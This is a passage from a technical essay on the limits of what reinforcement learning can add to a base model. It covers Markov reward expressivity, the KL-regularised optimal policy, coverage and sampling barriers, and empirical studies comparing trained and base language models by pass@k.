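$$\ln 2\,\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2.$$

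If a family of tasks makes up about a millionth of the training distribution ($2^{-20}$), $\eta$ is a thousandth of a bit, and the model then works only on this family, the bound is about 940. If the designer retrains the model to the same accuracy and gives the family a tenth of the data, the bound falls to about 2.6. The other nine tenths can repeat the old data, and the bound for the old tasks is then only about 0.12. This supports the common practice of mixing old data into fine-tuning to prevent forgetting.

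The guarantee requires that every task in use had some weight in training. It also assumes a small gap in average loss over the whole training distribution, which a finite sample can't ensure. If an event never appears in the sample, a network may give it zero probability, which makes the network's expected log loss infinite. Li and Teng show that squared error avoids this problem, and that the part of the squared error due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. The constants in that result depend on the distribution and the sequence length, so a designer can't use it to work out how many examples are needed.

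The problem is harder for agents because their actions affect which inputs they receive. A model trained on recordings of expert drivers has seen few cars drifting off the road. A small steering error can take it into a situation that its training hardly covered, where its bias largely determines the next action, and a second error takes it even further from the situations it was trained on. Genewein and colleagues also describe tests in which the leading models of the time could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but often played it badly. Giving the models more demonstrations often didn't help. The researchers conclude that such agents need training in which they act and observe the consequences.

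## What a reward signal can add in theory

A *base model* is a model that has finished pre-training but hasn't yet received any reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between using a reward to define a task and using it to leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. A reward can define a task perfectly without helping the agent learn it. For example, a program that gives a reward of 1 for a valid proof of some open conjecture defines its task exactly, but an agent that never finds a proof never receives a reward to learn from.

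### Tasks that no Markov reward defines

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, not on the history. Such a reward can specify any single deterministic policy without memory, because rewarding the agent only when it takes the policy's action makes that policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also points this out. A Markov reward may not be enough when a designer would accept several policies.

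Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and presses a left or a right button in each. The designer wants it to use different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the total discounted reward the agent collects in the first room by always pressing left or always pressing right there, and let $b_L$ and $b_R$ be the same for the second room. If LR stands for pressing left in the first room and right in the second, then

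$$V_{LR} + V_{RL} = (a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L) = V_{LL} + V_{RR}.$$

If both wanted policies had a higher value than both unwanted ones, the left-hand side would be larger than the right-hand side. So no Markov reward expresses this task. Abel and colleagues give a similar two-state example, and another in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward with memory solves the problem. In the two rooms, it could equal 1 whenever the agent presses a different button from last time.

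"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). It proves that for each kind, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express. It also gives polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each one with every policy that differs from it in a single action, and uses linear programming to look for a reward that gives the acceptable policies higher value than the others.

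In experiments with randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters to designers who don't know where an agent will operate.

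### What the reward hypothesis assumes

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must be like for this to hold. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and prove that a Markov reward captures the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

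- *Completeness*: of any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same experience in front of two histories can weaken the preference between them by a factor that depends on that experience, but can't reverse it.

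The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility. They guarantee a utility $u$ for every history, and the fifth lets the designer split this utility into rewards one step at a time:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with the experience $t$ and continues with $h$, and the discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The two-room task violates the fifth condition because the designer prefers a right press in the second room after a left press in the first, but the preference reverses after a right press in the first.

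Without the fifth condition, a reward that depends on the history still works. The reward for each new experience equals the change in utility that experience brings, but whoever computes the reward may need to remember the entire history.

Some reasonable goals also violate the first four conditions, and then even memory doesn't help. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals with constraints, such as maximising a taxi's income while keeping its expected damage within a limit. Suppose the limit is 1, a slow trip earns 1 and causes no damage, and a fast trip earns 3 and causes damage of 2. The slow trip is better because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi makes the trip only if a coin lands tails, and otherwise stays parked. The slow trip then has an expected income of 0.5. The fast trip has an expected income of 1.5 and expected damage of 1, which is within the limit. The fast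 trip is now better, although both options changed in the same way, so the goal violates independence.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) looks for exact conditions under which Markov rewards can express three such classes of goals: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and *modal* ones, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the hypothesis leaves out goals whose values can't be compared. These limits on what rewards can express are real, but they matter less to a designer who has one definite behaviour in mind, because a reward that depends on the history can single out that behaviour.

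### The best policy near a base model

Trainers usually reward a language model for good responses but also penalise it for moving away from its base model, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. For one prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the base model's probability for the response $y$, $R(y)$ the reward, and $q(y)$ the probability after training. The trainer maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

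The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the best $q$ with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $q(y)$ to zero gives

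$$R(y) - \beta\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $q(y)$ and choosing $\lambda$ so that the total is 1 gives

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}p_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}}.$$

So the best policy multiplies each base probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a behaviour has a base probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the behaviour's probability rises to about 2 per cent. With $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier is about 485 million and the probability is 99.8 per cent.

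| Base probability | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 2.2% | 99.8% | above 99.99% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.000002% | 0.05% | 99.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is abrupt because making the behaviour certain brings a reward of 1 but also a penalty of $\beta\ln 10^6$, or $13.8\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty would be 1.38, which is more than the reward, while at $\beta = 0.05$ it is only 0.69. The probability of the behaviour passes one half at a $\beta$ of about 0.072. Li and Liu note that a small change in the training settings can therefore look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

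The formula also shows that the trained model keeps the base model's bias between methods that earn the same reward. If two methods of solving a problem earn the same reward and the base model uses one 99 times as often as the other, the trained model does too.

A behaviour with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero for every positive $\beta$. Any behaviour with a nonzero base probability can in principle become almost certain if the penalty is small enough. But the formula describes the best policy for a trainer who knows the reward of every possible response, while real trainers only learn the rewards of responses they try.

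### Finding the behaviour

Suppose a task takes 40 steps, and the base model gets each step right with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The task is much like the earlier lock with a 40-digit code. If the reward arrives only at the end and requires every step to be right, the first success takes about $10^{12}$ attempts on average. If a checker instead scores each step and the model can retry a step until it is right, the whole task takes about 80 tries at single steps on average.

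Partial feedback falls in between. If a checker scores the work after every tenth step and the model can retry from the last checkpoint, the model needs about 1,024 attempts at each of the four stretches, or about 4,096 in all. A more reliable base model also needs far fewer attempts. If each step is right with probability 0.9, a complete solution turns up about once in 68 attempts, so final rewards are enough.

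The usual training methods depend on such successes. *Policy gradient* methods sample a response and adjust the weights to make it more likely in proportion to its reward. In the simplest version, a response with no reward leaves the weights unchanged. More complex versions make failures less likely, but ruling out one of a trillion possible answers gives very little information about the right one. A model that never samples the right answer never receives the reward for it, like the agent with the dogmatic prior.

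Even with the exact gradient, training is slow when the rewarded behaviour is improbable at the start. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of that behaviour, which has probability $p$. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the parameter is $p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 when $p$ is one half but about a millionth when $p$ is $10^{-6}$. Following the gradient from a small initial $p$ up to one half takes time roughly proportional to $1/p$.

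### Coverage

What matters for finding a behaviour is therefore how much probability the base model gives to good responses, or its *coverage*. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a *coverage profile* that compares a model $\hat\pi$ with a distribution $\pi$ of good responses:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

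This is the share of good responses that the model produces at least $N$ times less often than it should, so a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for *Best-of-N* to work. This method samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Coverage can rank models differently from log loss, the quantity pre-training minimises. Suppose each prompt has one right answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 1/100 on every prompt. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90 per cent of prompts and $e^{-40}$ on the rest. B has the lower average log loss (4.0 nats, against 4.6 for A) and is far more likely to be right with one sample per prompt. But with 1,000 samples per prompt, A produces the right answer at least once on more than 99.99 per cent of prompts, and B does so on only about 90 per cent.

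Log loss does give some guarantee. Chen and colleagues show that $\text{Cov}_N \le \text{KL}/(\ln N - 1)$, where KL is the KL divergence of the model from the data. On the order of $e^{\text{KL}/\varepsilon}$ samples are therefore enough to bring the failure rate down to $\varepsilon$. For model B and a failure rate of 10 per cent, this is $e^{40}$, and B does need about that many to make progress on its bad prompts. But the divergence of a whole response usually grows with its length, so for long responses the guarantee requires impractically many samples.

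Their main theorem is more encouraging. Under what they call the *coverage principle*, a model that maximises the likelihood of its training data tends towards good coverage. Its coverage improves with more data faster than its log loss does, and doesn't get worse for longer sequences. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, whereas coverage at the end of training didn't depend on length. Training for longer could still make coverage worse while the divergence kept falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss wasn't always the best one to sample from.

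A coin that rarely lands heads shows how log loss and the coverage profile can differ. If heads has a probability of 0.001, there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 tosses contain no heads. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then zero and the expected log loss is infinite. But the model is wrong about only one toss in a thousand, so its coverage profile is only 0.001 for any $N$ of 2 or more. The model is excellent if all tosses matter equally, but useless if the later reward is for heads, because it never produces them.

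The principle also assumes that the training data contain good responses. If only one in ten responses to a task is correct, the upper bound on the failure rate for that task is ten times as high, and bringing it back down takes ten times as many samples.

### Can clever exploration replace coverage?

A trainer can use exploration algorithms, which select responses that are likely to be informative, rather than rely on sampling good responses by chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examine how much these algorithms can achieve with a poor base model, and find that the answer differs for the data and the computation required.

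In this setting, $d$ known features describe each response, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a trainer who has learned the weights can predict the reward of untried responses. An existing algorithm, XPO, therefore needs a number of rewarded examples that grows only with $d^2$ and the required accuracy, however poor the base model's coverage is.

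Knowing how to score a response doesn't produce one with a high score, however. Someone still has to find it among exponentially many. Foster and colleagues measure the difficulty by a *coverage coefficient*, the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability above the base model's:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{q^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

They prove that any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from such models needs, in the worst case, a number of samples on the order of the smaller of $C$ and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. For the one-in-a-million behaviour with $\beta = 0.05$, $C$ is about 998,000, so the trainer has to generate about a million responses, even though it may need only a few rewards.

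The SpannerSampling algorithm comes close to this limit. It uses extra samples from the base model to narrow the search to a manageable set of informative responses, then collects rewards for those. Methods that only modify the training objective and explore by sampling from the current model can't match it in polynomial time.

Exploring one token at a time can take much less computation than exploring whole responses. Under further assumptions about the features, the computation depends on the coverage of each token instead of the whole response. In the 40-step task, the coverage coefficient is about $10^{12}$ for a whole solution but 2 for a single step.

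### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove bounds for policy gradient methods of the kind that trainers use. Their model writes a response of $N$ tokens, choosing each from $k$ options. As in Foster's setting, training changes only the weights on fixed features, like training a transformer with every layer frozen except the last. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. They also assume a *margin* $\gamma$, meaning that some weight vector of length 1 scores each correct next token at least $\gamma$ above every wrong one, provided the tokens before it are correct.

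The easy case is a prompt on which the base model already gives the correct response a reasonable probability $\alpha$. Apart from logarithmic factors, about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward checks are enough to reduce the error on such prompts to $\varepsilon$. The cost grows only in proportion to the rarity of the correct response.

The bound on the error over all prompts uses the *likelihood quantile*. At level $\varepsilon$, this is the largest probability $q$ such that the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $q$ on a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of prompts. Suppose responses have 128 tokens with 32 options each. On 90 per cent of prompts the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least 1/100, and on the rest it does no better than guessing every token. To reach an error of 20 per cent, the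 trainer needs roughly $105/\gamma^2$ reward checks. To reach 5 per cent, the model must solve some of the prompts on which the base model does no better than guessing, and the bound rises to about $32^{128}/\gamma^2$, where $32^{128}$ is about $5 \times 10^{192}$.

A better algorithm wouldn't remove the jump. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct base models and features for which every method whose only feedback is whether a complete response is right needs about as many checks. In the worst case, better pre-training doesn't help either. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, no pre-training method can guarantee better results than random guessing at level $\varepsilon$. With somewhat more examples, ordinary pre-training reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$ by itself, so the final reward can add little.

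With *process rewards*, a checker reports after each token whether the response so far is correct. This replaces the exponential term $k^N$ in the bound with $Nk$, which is 4,096 in the example. For 40 steps with two options each, the two expressions give the $10^{12}$ attempts and 80 tries calculated earlier. The base model now only needs to give the next correct token a fair chance once the earlier ones are right, instead of having to produce a whole correct response.

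The theorem about process rewards makes a strong assumption about the checker. Since each prompt has only one correct response, anyone with a perfect checker could find the answer by trying at most 32 tokens at each position. Such a checker is nearly equivalent to a demonstration, and it supplies most of the new information. The checker will be hard to build when a task has many valid solutions, or when nobody can tell a promising first step from a dead end. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn a reliable checker efficiently.

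Their experiment used the same sizes, 128 tokens and 32 options. For four of the 32 prompt clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. Training with final rewards used 4,000 batches of 1,024 samples. Even if all four million samples had gone to a single prompt from these four clusters, and its probability had stayed at the starting value, the expected number of successes would have been less than 0.000005. The four probabilities stayed at zero with final rewards, but their average rose with process rewards.

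They also compared the language model Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The trained model did better over most of the range, but each model failed all 64 attempts on its hardest problems. This fits the theory but only weakly supports it, because 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a success probability of 1 in 1,000 from zero.

### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu propose names for the two sides of the barrier. Training *elicits* a capability if it makes more frequent what the base model could already produce in practice. It *creates* one if it changes what the model can reach. They call the set of behaviours within reach the *accessible support*, and they divide the possibilities into four:

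| Where the behaviour lies | What can bring it out |
|---|---|
| The base model often produces it | Demonstrations or rewards, with similar results |
| The base model produces it rarely, but repeated sampling finds it | Rewards, or demonstrations selected from many samples |
| It lies beyond a chain of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, tools, or rewards for the steps |
| The base model gives it no probability | New data or other new information |

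This division differs from the usual one between imitation and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions is only imitation, but it can give a model abilities it would never have found alone. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the base model may only change how often the model produces each output. Li and Liu therefore think comparisons between the two methods mean little unless researchers also state where the demonstrations came from.

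The boundary between eliciting a behaviour and creating one depends on the sampling budget. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million is out of reach for someone who draws 100 samples, but almost certain to turn up for someone who draws ten million. Whether training appears to have created the behaviour or elicited it therefore depends on the trainer's resources as much as on the model. The boundary also moves during training. Once a model can reliably do tasks of ten steps, tasks of twenty may come within reach, so a series of rounds that each only elicit behaviour can still produce a model very different from the base model. The distinction is most useful for deciding what evidence to require, because a higher score after training doesn't establish a new capability unless someone has checked what the base model does with many more attempts.

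### Pre-training that leaves room for reward

If coverage limits what reward can add, designers can try to provide coverage in advance. *Behavioural cloning*, the standard way to pre-train a robot, fits a policy to recorded demonstrations. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that cloning can leave out the actions that later training needs. In the simplest case, with finitely many states and actions, cloning gives each action the frequency it had in the data. If a demonstrator had ten possible actions and used the same one on all five visits to a state, the clone gives the other nine a probability of zero. The clone will never try them, even if the demonstrator uses one of them a tenth of the time. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct tasks in which no amount of practice with the cloned policy can produce a good one.

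Making the robot act at random now and then restores coverage, but random actions do harm in states where the right action is already clear. To keep the policy as good as the clone, the designer has to make random actions rarer as the number of demonstrations grows, which makes the missing actions rare too.

Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness only where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. They start from a uniform prior over what the demonstrator might do and average over the posterior. For an action seen $n_a$ times in $n$ visits, with $A$ possible actions, this gives a probability of

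$$\frac{n_a + 1}{n + A}.$$

After five identical choices among ten actions, the chosen action has a probability of 6/15 and each of the others has 1/15. After 1,000 identical choices, each of the others still has a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Like Solomonoff's mixture, the average gives some probability to everything that its hypotheses allow.

The final policy mixes a small share of this posterior policy into the clone. For tasks with $A$ actions and $H$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, it gives each of the demonstrator's less common actions at least about $1/(A+H)$ of the probability the demonstrator gives it. With ten actions and 20 steps, it needs about 30 times as many samples as the demonstrator. Before any reward is used, the policy's performance guarantee is as good as the clone's, up to a constant factor. No method with such a guarantee can raise the coverage much above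 $1/A$.

Real robots have continuous actions, so the method approximates the posterior. It trains several predictors on resampled versions of the data, measures how much they disagree in each state, and adds noise of that size to the demonstrated actions during pre-training. On three simulated tasks, the robot practised 1,000 times, and the results were then used to choose among sampled actions. Success rates were 74, 75 and 52 per cent, compared with 59, 70 and 45 per cent after ordinary cloning. On the second task, a simpler way of adding noise did slightly better, at 78 per cent. The gains are useful but modest, and because the clone already succeeded fairly often on these tasks, they don't show that a wider prior can make a task learnable when the clone always fails at it.

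### How firm is the barrier?

One objection is that language models almost never give anything a probability of exactly zero. They compute probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each token's score and rescales the results, and an exponential is always positive. The bottom row of the earlier table then never applies, and the KL-regularised optimum can favour any response.

This is correct, but a response that is possible in theory is often still unreachable in practice. A response of 128 tokens that the model can only guess has a probability of about $10^{-193}$. With a $\beta$ below about 0.002, the best policy would make it more likely than not. But nobody will ever sample it, so the trainer won't learn that it deserves a reward. Li and Liu therefore define support by what is reachable in practice, and the barrier theorems concern probabilities close to random guessing,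 not zeros. Sampling can also reintroduce exact zeros, because many methods keep only the 50 most likely tokens, or the most likely ones that together make up 95 per cent of the probability, and discard the rest.

A better objection is that all responses share the same weights, so rewarding one can raise the probability of others that the model has never sampled. Suppose all 40 steps of the long task use one skill, which the model also needs for five-step tasks. At first it solves one five-step task in 32, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on these tasks raises its reliability to 95 per cent per step, it will solve the long task about once in eight attempts, whereas the base model would need about $10^{12}$.

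The theorems don't rule this out. The lower bounds hold for features chosen to make learning hard, and they don't show that a real language model's features are as unhelpful. Foster's result on data efficiency even depends on rewards for some responses revealing the value of others.

But sharing only helps with what the tasks have in common. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's experiment, each correct token depended on the previous token, by a rule that was the same for every prompt, and on the prompt's cluster, by a rule that was largely separate for each cluster. The model could learn the first rule from successes on other prompts, but hardly anything about the second. For the four hardest clusters, it could learn the second rule only from rewards on their own prompts, and it never received final rewards for those.

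## What reinforcement learning has added in language models

The theorems about base models predict that rewards for final answers will make a language model's occasional successes more frequent, but won't teach it to do things it never does. Researchers have tested this mainly with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program gives each response a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it doesn't. The program might, for instance, compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run tests on code.

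### Giving the base model more attempts

A trained model that solves more problems at the first attempt may have learned something new, or it may only succeed more often on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*) gave both models many attempts at each problem and measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

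They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, each against a version trained with rewards for correct mathematical answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 per cent at 128 attempts. Another trained model began nearly 30 per cent ahead and still fell behind. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

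A simple example shows how the curves cross. Suppose a base model has a 0.05 probability of solving each problem per attempt, and training raises this to 0.6 on 80 per cent of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 48 per cent and the base model 5 per cent. With more attempts, the trained model can never solve more than 80 per cent, while the base model passes that figure at 32 attempts and reaches 99.9 per cent at 128.

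Training can cause such losses because a policy gradient favours methods that are already common. If a model gives response $i$ the probability $p_i$, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to that response's score is $p_i(R_i - \bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the average reward. Suppose the model uses a correct method A 30 per cent of the time and a correct method B 1 per cent of the time, each earning a reward of 1, and otherwise fails. The score of A then grows 30 times as fast as that of B. This is harmless on problems that both methods solve, but all problems share the same weights, so the model may come to prefer A everywhere and lose the problems that only B solves. If a method's share falls from 5 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the chance that it appears at least once in 128 attempts drops from 99.9 to 1.3 per cent.

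This explanation is probably incomplete. It suggests that a KL penalty should help, since the best policy under such a penalty keeps the original ratio between equally good methods. But Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty left first-attempt scores about the same and made pass@128 much worse. They also found that raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

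In one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 steadily fell. In the same study, the trained model's first-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 with each of six training algorithms, so the training was far from perfect even as a way of selecting good answers.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every $k$. DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained methods that the smaller model rarely or never found, and a reward of 0 or 1 can't convey those methods.

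### Lucky answers and rare ones

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly at random would solve 23 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts and 64 per cent within 1,024. To check for luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers on problems that the models solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On a set of school problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the results for programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck, show the same pattern.

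*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure than pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. It concludes that rewarding right answers also promotes sound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. This could happen because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. If half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and 90 per cent of those reach the right answer compared with 10 per cent of the rest, then 90 per cent of the rewarded attempts are sound. A base model's pass@k can therefore overstate its ability to reason soundly, because it also counts right answers reached by unsound reasoning. But the sound attempts in this example existed before the reward, so the finding is compatible with the view that reward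 only selects among kinds of reasoning the base model already produces.

Chance also affects which problems a model appears to solve. If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.5 per cent, 256 attempts will include at least one success 72 per cent of the time. Two sets of 256 attempts by the same model would therefore disagree on about 40 per cent of such problems. A few newly solved problems are weak evidence of a new ability, so one has to compare the number of problems gained with the number lost.

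*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across the models and benchmarks examined, reinforcement learning left more problems with no correct answer where there had been at least one than the reverse. Some trained models became less certain about individual tokens but gave fewer distinct final answers, so text that looks more varied needn't contain more varied solutions.

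Selection still matters. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts is useless to anyone who can't recognise the right answer, and training can turn it into one that is usually right.

### Setting the starting probability by hand

In these comparisons, pre-training had determined how likely each success was. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) set this probability themselves in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The target was an exact line from the film *Forrest Gump*. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the line more likely and another to make it less likely, and left a third unchanged. Then they trained all three, rewarding only responses that contained the whole line. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the line before and after this training.

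| Model | Probability raised | Unchanged | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 → 99.6 | 3.5 → 99.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 → 98.7 | 0.5 → 10.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 → 92.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0 → 0 |

As the theory predicts, no model that started at zero learned the line. But the starting probability doesn't fully explain how much a model learns. Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, rewarding it for the right answer. Its success rate started at 3.9 per cent, slightly above Qwen2-7B's 3.5 per cent for the film line, but rose only to 10.2 per cent.

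The problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so the solutions lie on two lines. One line contains 67 of them and the other 51, and both contain (0, 0), so there are 117 solutions. When a second language model gave partial credit for five parts of the known solution, the success rate rose to 92.2 per cent. For the film line, a reward for getting closer to the exact wording raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50 per cent.

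The evidence from Clay and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that a detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviours with vanishing probability in the base model. A success rate of 3.9 per cent, or about one in 26, is not vanishing. In the copy of the model whose success rate they had reduced to zero, even the detailed reward did not raise that rate, although the model did earn more partial credit. The detailed rewards, like the matching reward, also worked partly as demonstrations, because their designers already had the film line or the solution.

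Some language models improve when trained with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Clay and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got better at mathematics after training on 100 mathematical prompts with random rewards. They explain that a model's most common answers receive the most rewards by chance and so become more common. This helps if those answers are mostly right. With another model, OLMo 3, the same procedure cut the score on school mathematics from 86 to about 32 per cent. An improvement after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the rewards, unless random rewards fail to produce the same improvement.

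### Problems on which every attempt fails

Most of these experiments used an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Responses with a positive $\hat A_i$ become more likely. If every response in the group fails, every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With a success rate of one in a thousand and groups of eight, every response fails in 99.2 per cent of groups. Many problems that count as solvable at $k = 1{,}024$ are therefore nearly useless for training.

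Longer training gives rare successes more time to appear, and practice on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones. ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that prolonged, carefully controlled training expands what a model can solve. It shares several authors with *The Invisible Leash?*, and the two papers' conclusions are compatible, because a model can become able to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others. Longer training doesn't involve a teacher's solutions, so any gain from it is evidence that reward itself can expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training went on, but they left open whether training on a much larger scale would eventually surpass the base model.

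Cai and colleagues use a teacher to help a model learn from problems it cannot solve on its own. In each of three rounds, they sample up to 256 answers per training problem to find which problems the model can solve. They then fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, half barely within its reach and half just beyond it, before training it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

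This gain is too large to be chance. The method solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, and failed in only 38 cases that a base model had solved. But the gain didn't come from reward alone, because the teacher also supplied solutions that the models couldn't find. Cai and colleagues compare only the base model, GRPO alone and the full method, so their results don't show how much the teacher's solutions would have achieved without the rewards.

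Their table also contains a result that favours reward. GRPO alone raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, slightly more than the full method did. Both models had the same sampling budget, which makes me less cautious about this figure, but some starting scores still look too low.

A DeepSeek model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt. Part of the improvement from reinforcement learning may therefore come from learning to give answers in the expected format or length.

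### Combining skills

A model might also reach new behaviour by combining skills it already has. Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models on functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately and withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), the models then learned the combination through reinforcement learning, and what they learned carried over to new settings.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the earlier supervised training had included two-part chains, the model learned from rewards to solve chains of three to five parts. Without such examples, the model did not improve, although it could solve each part separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with rewards scored more than 69 per cent on many separate mathematical skills,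 but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required two of those skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

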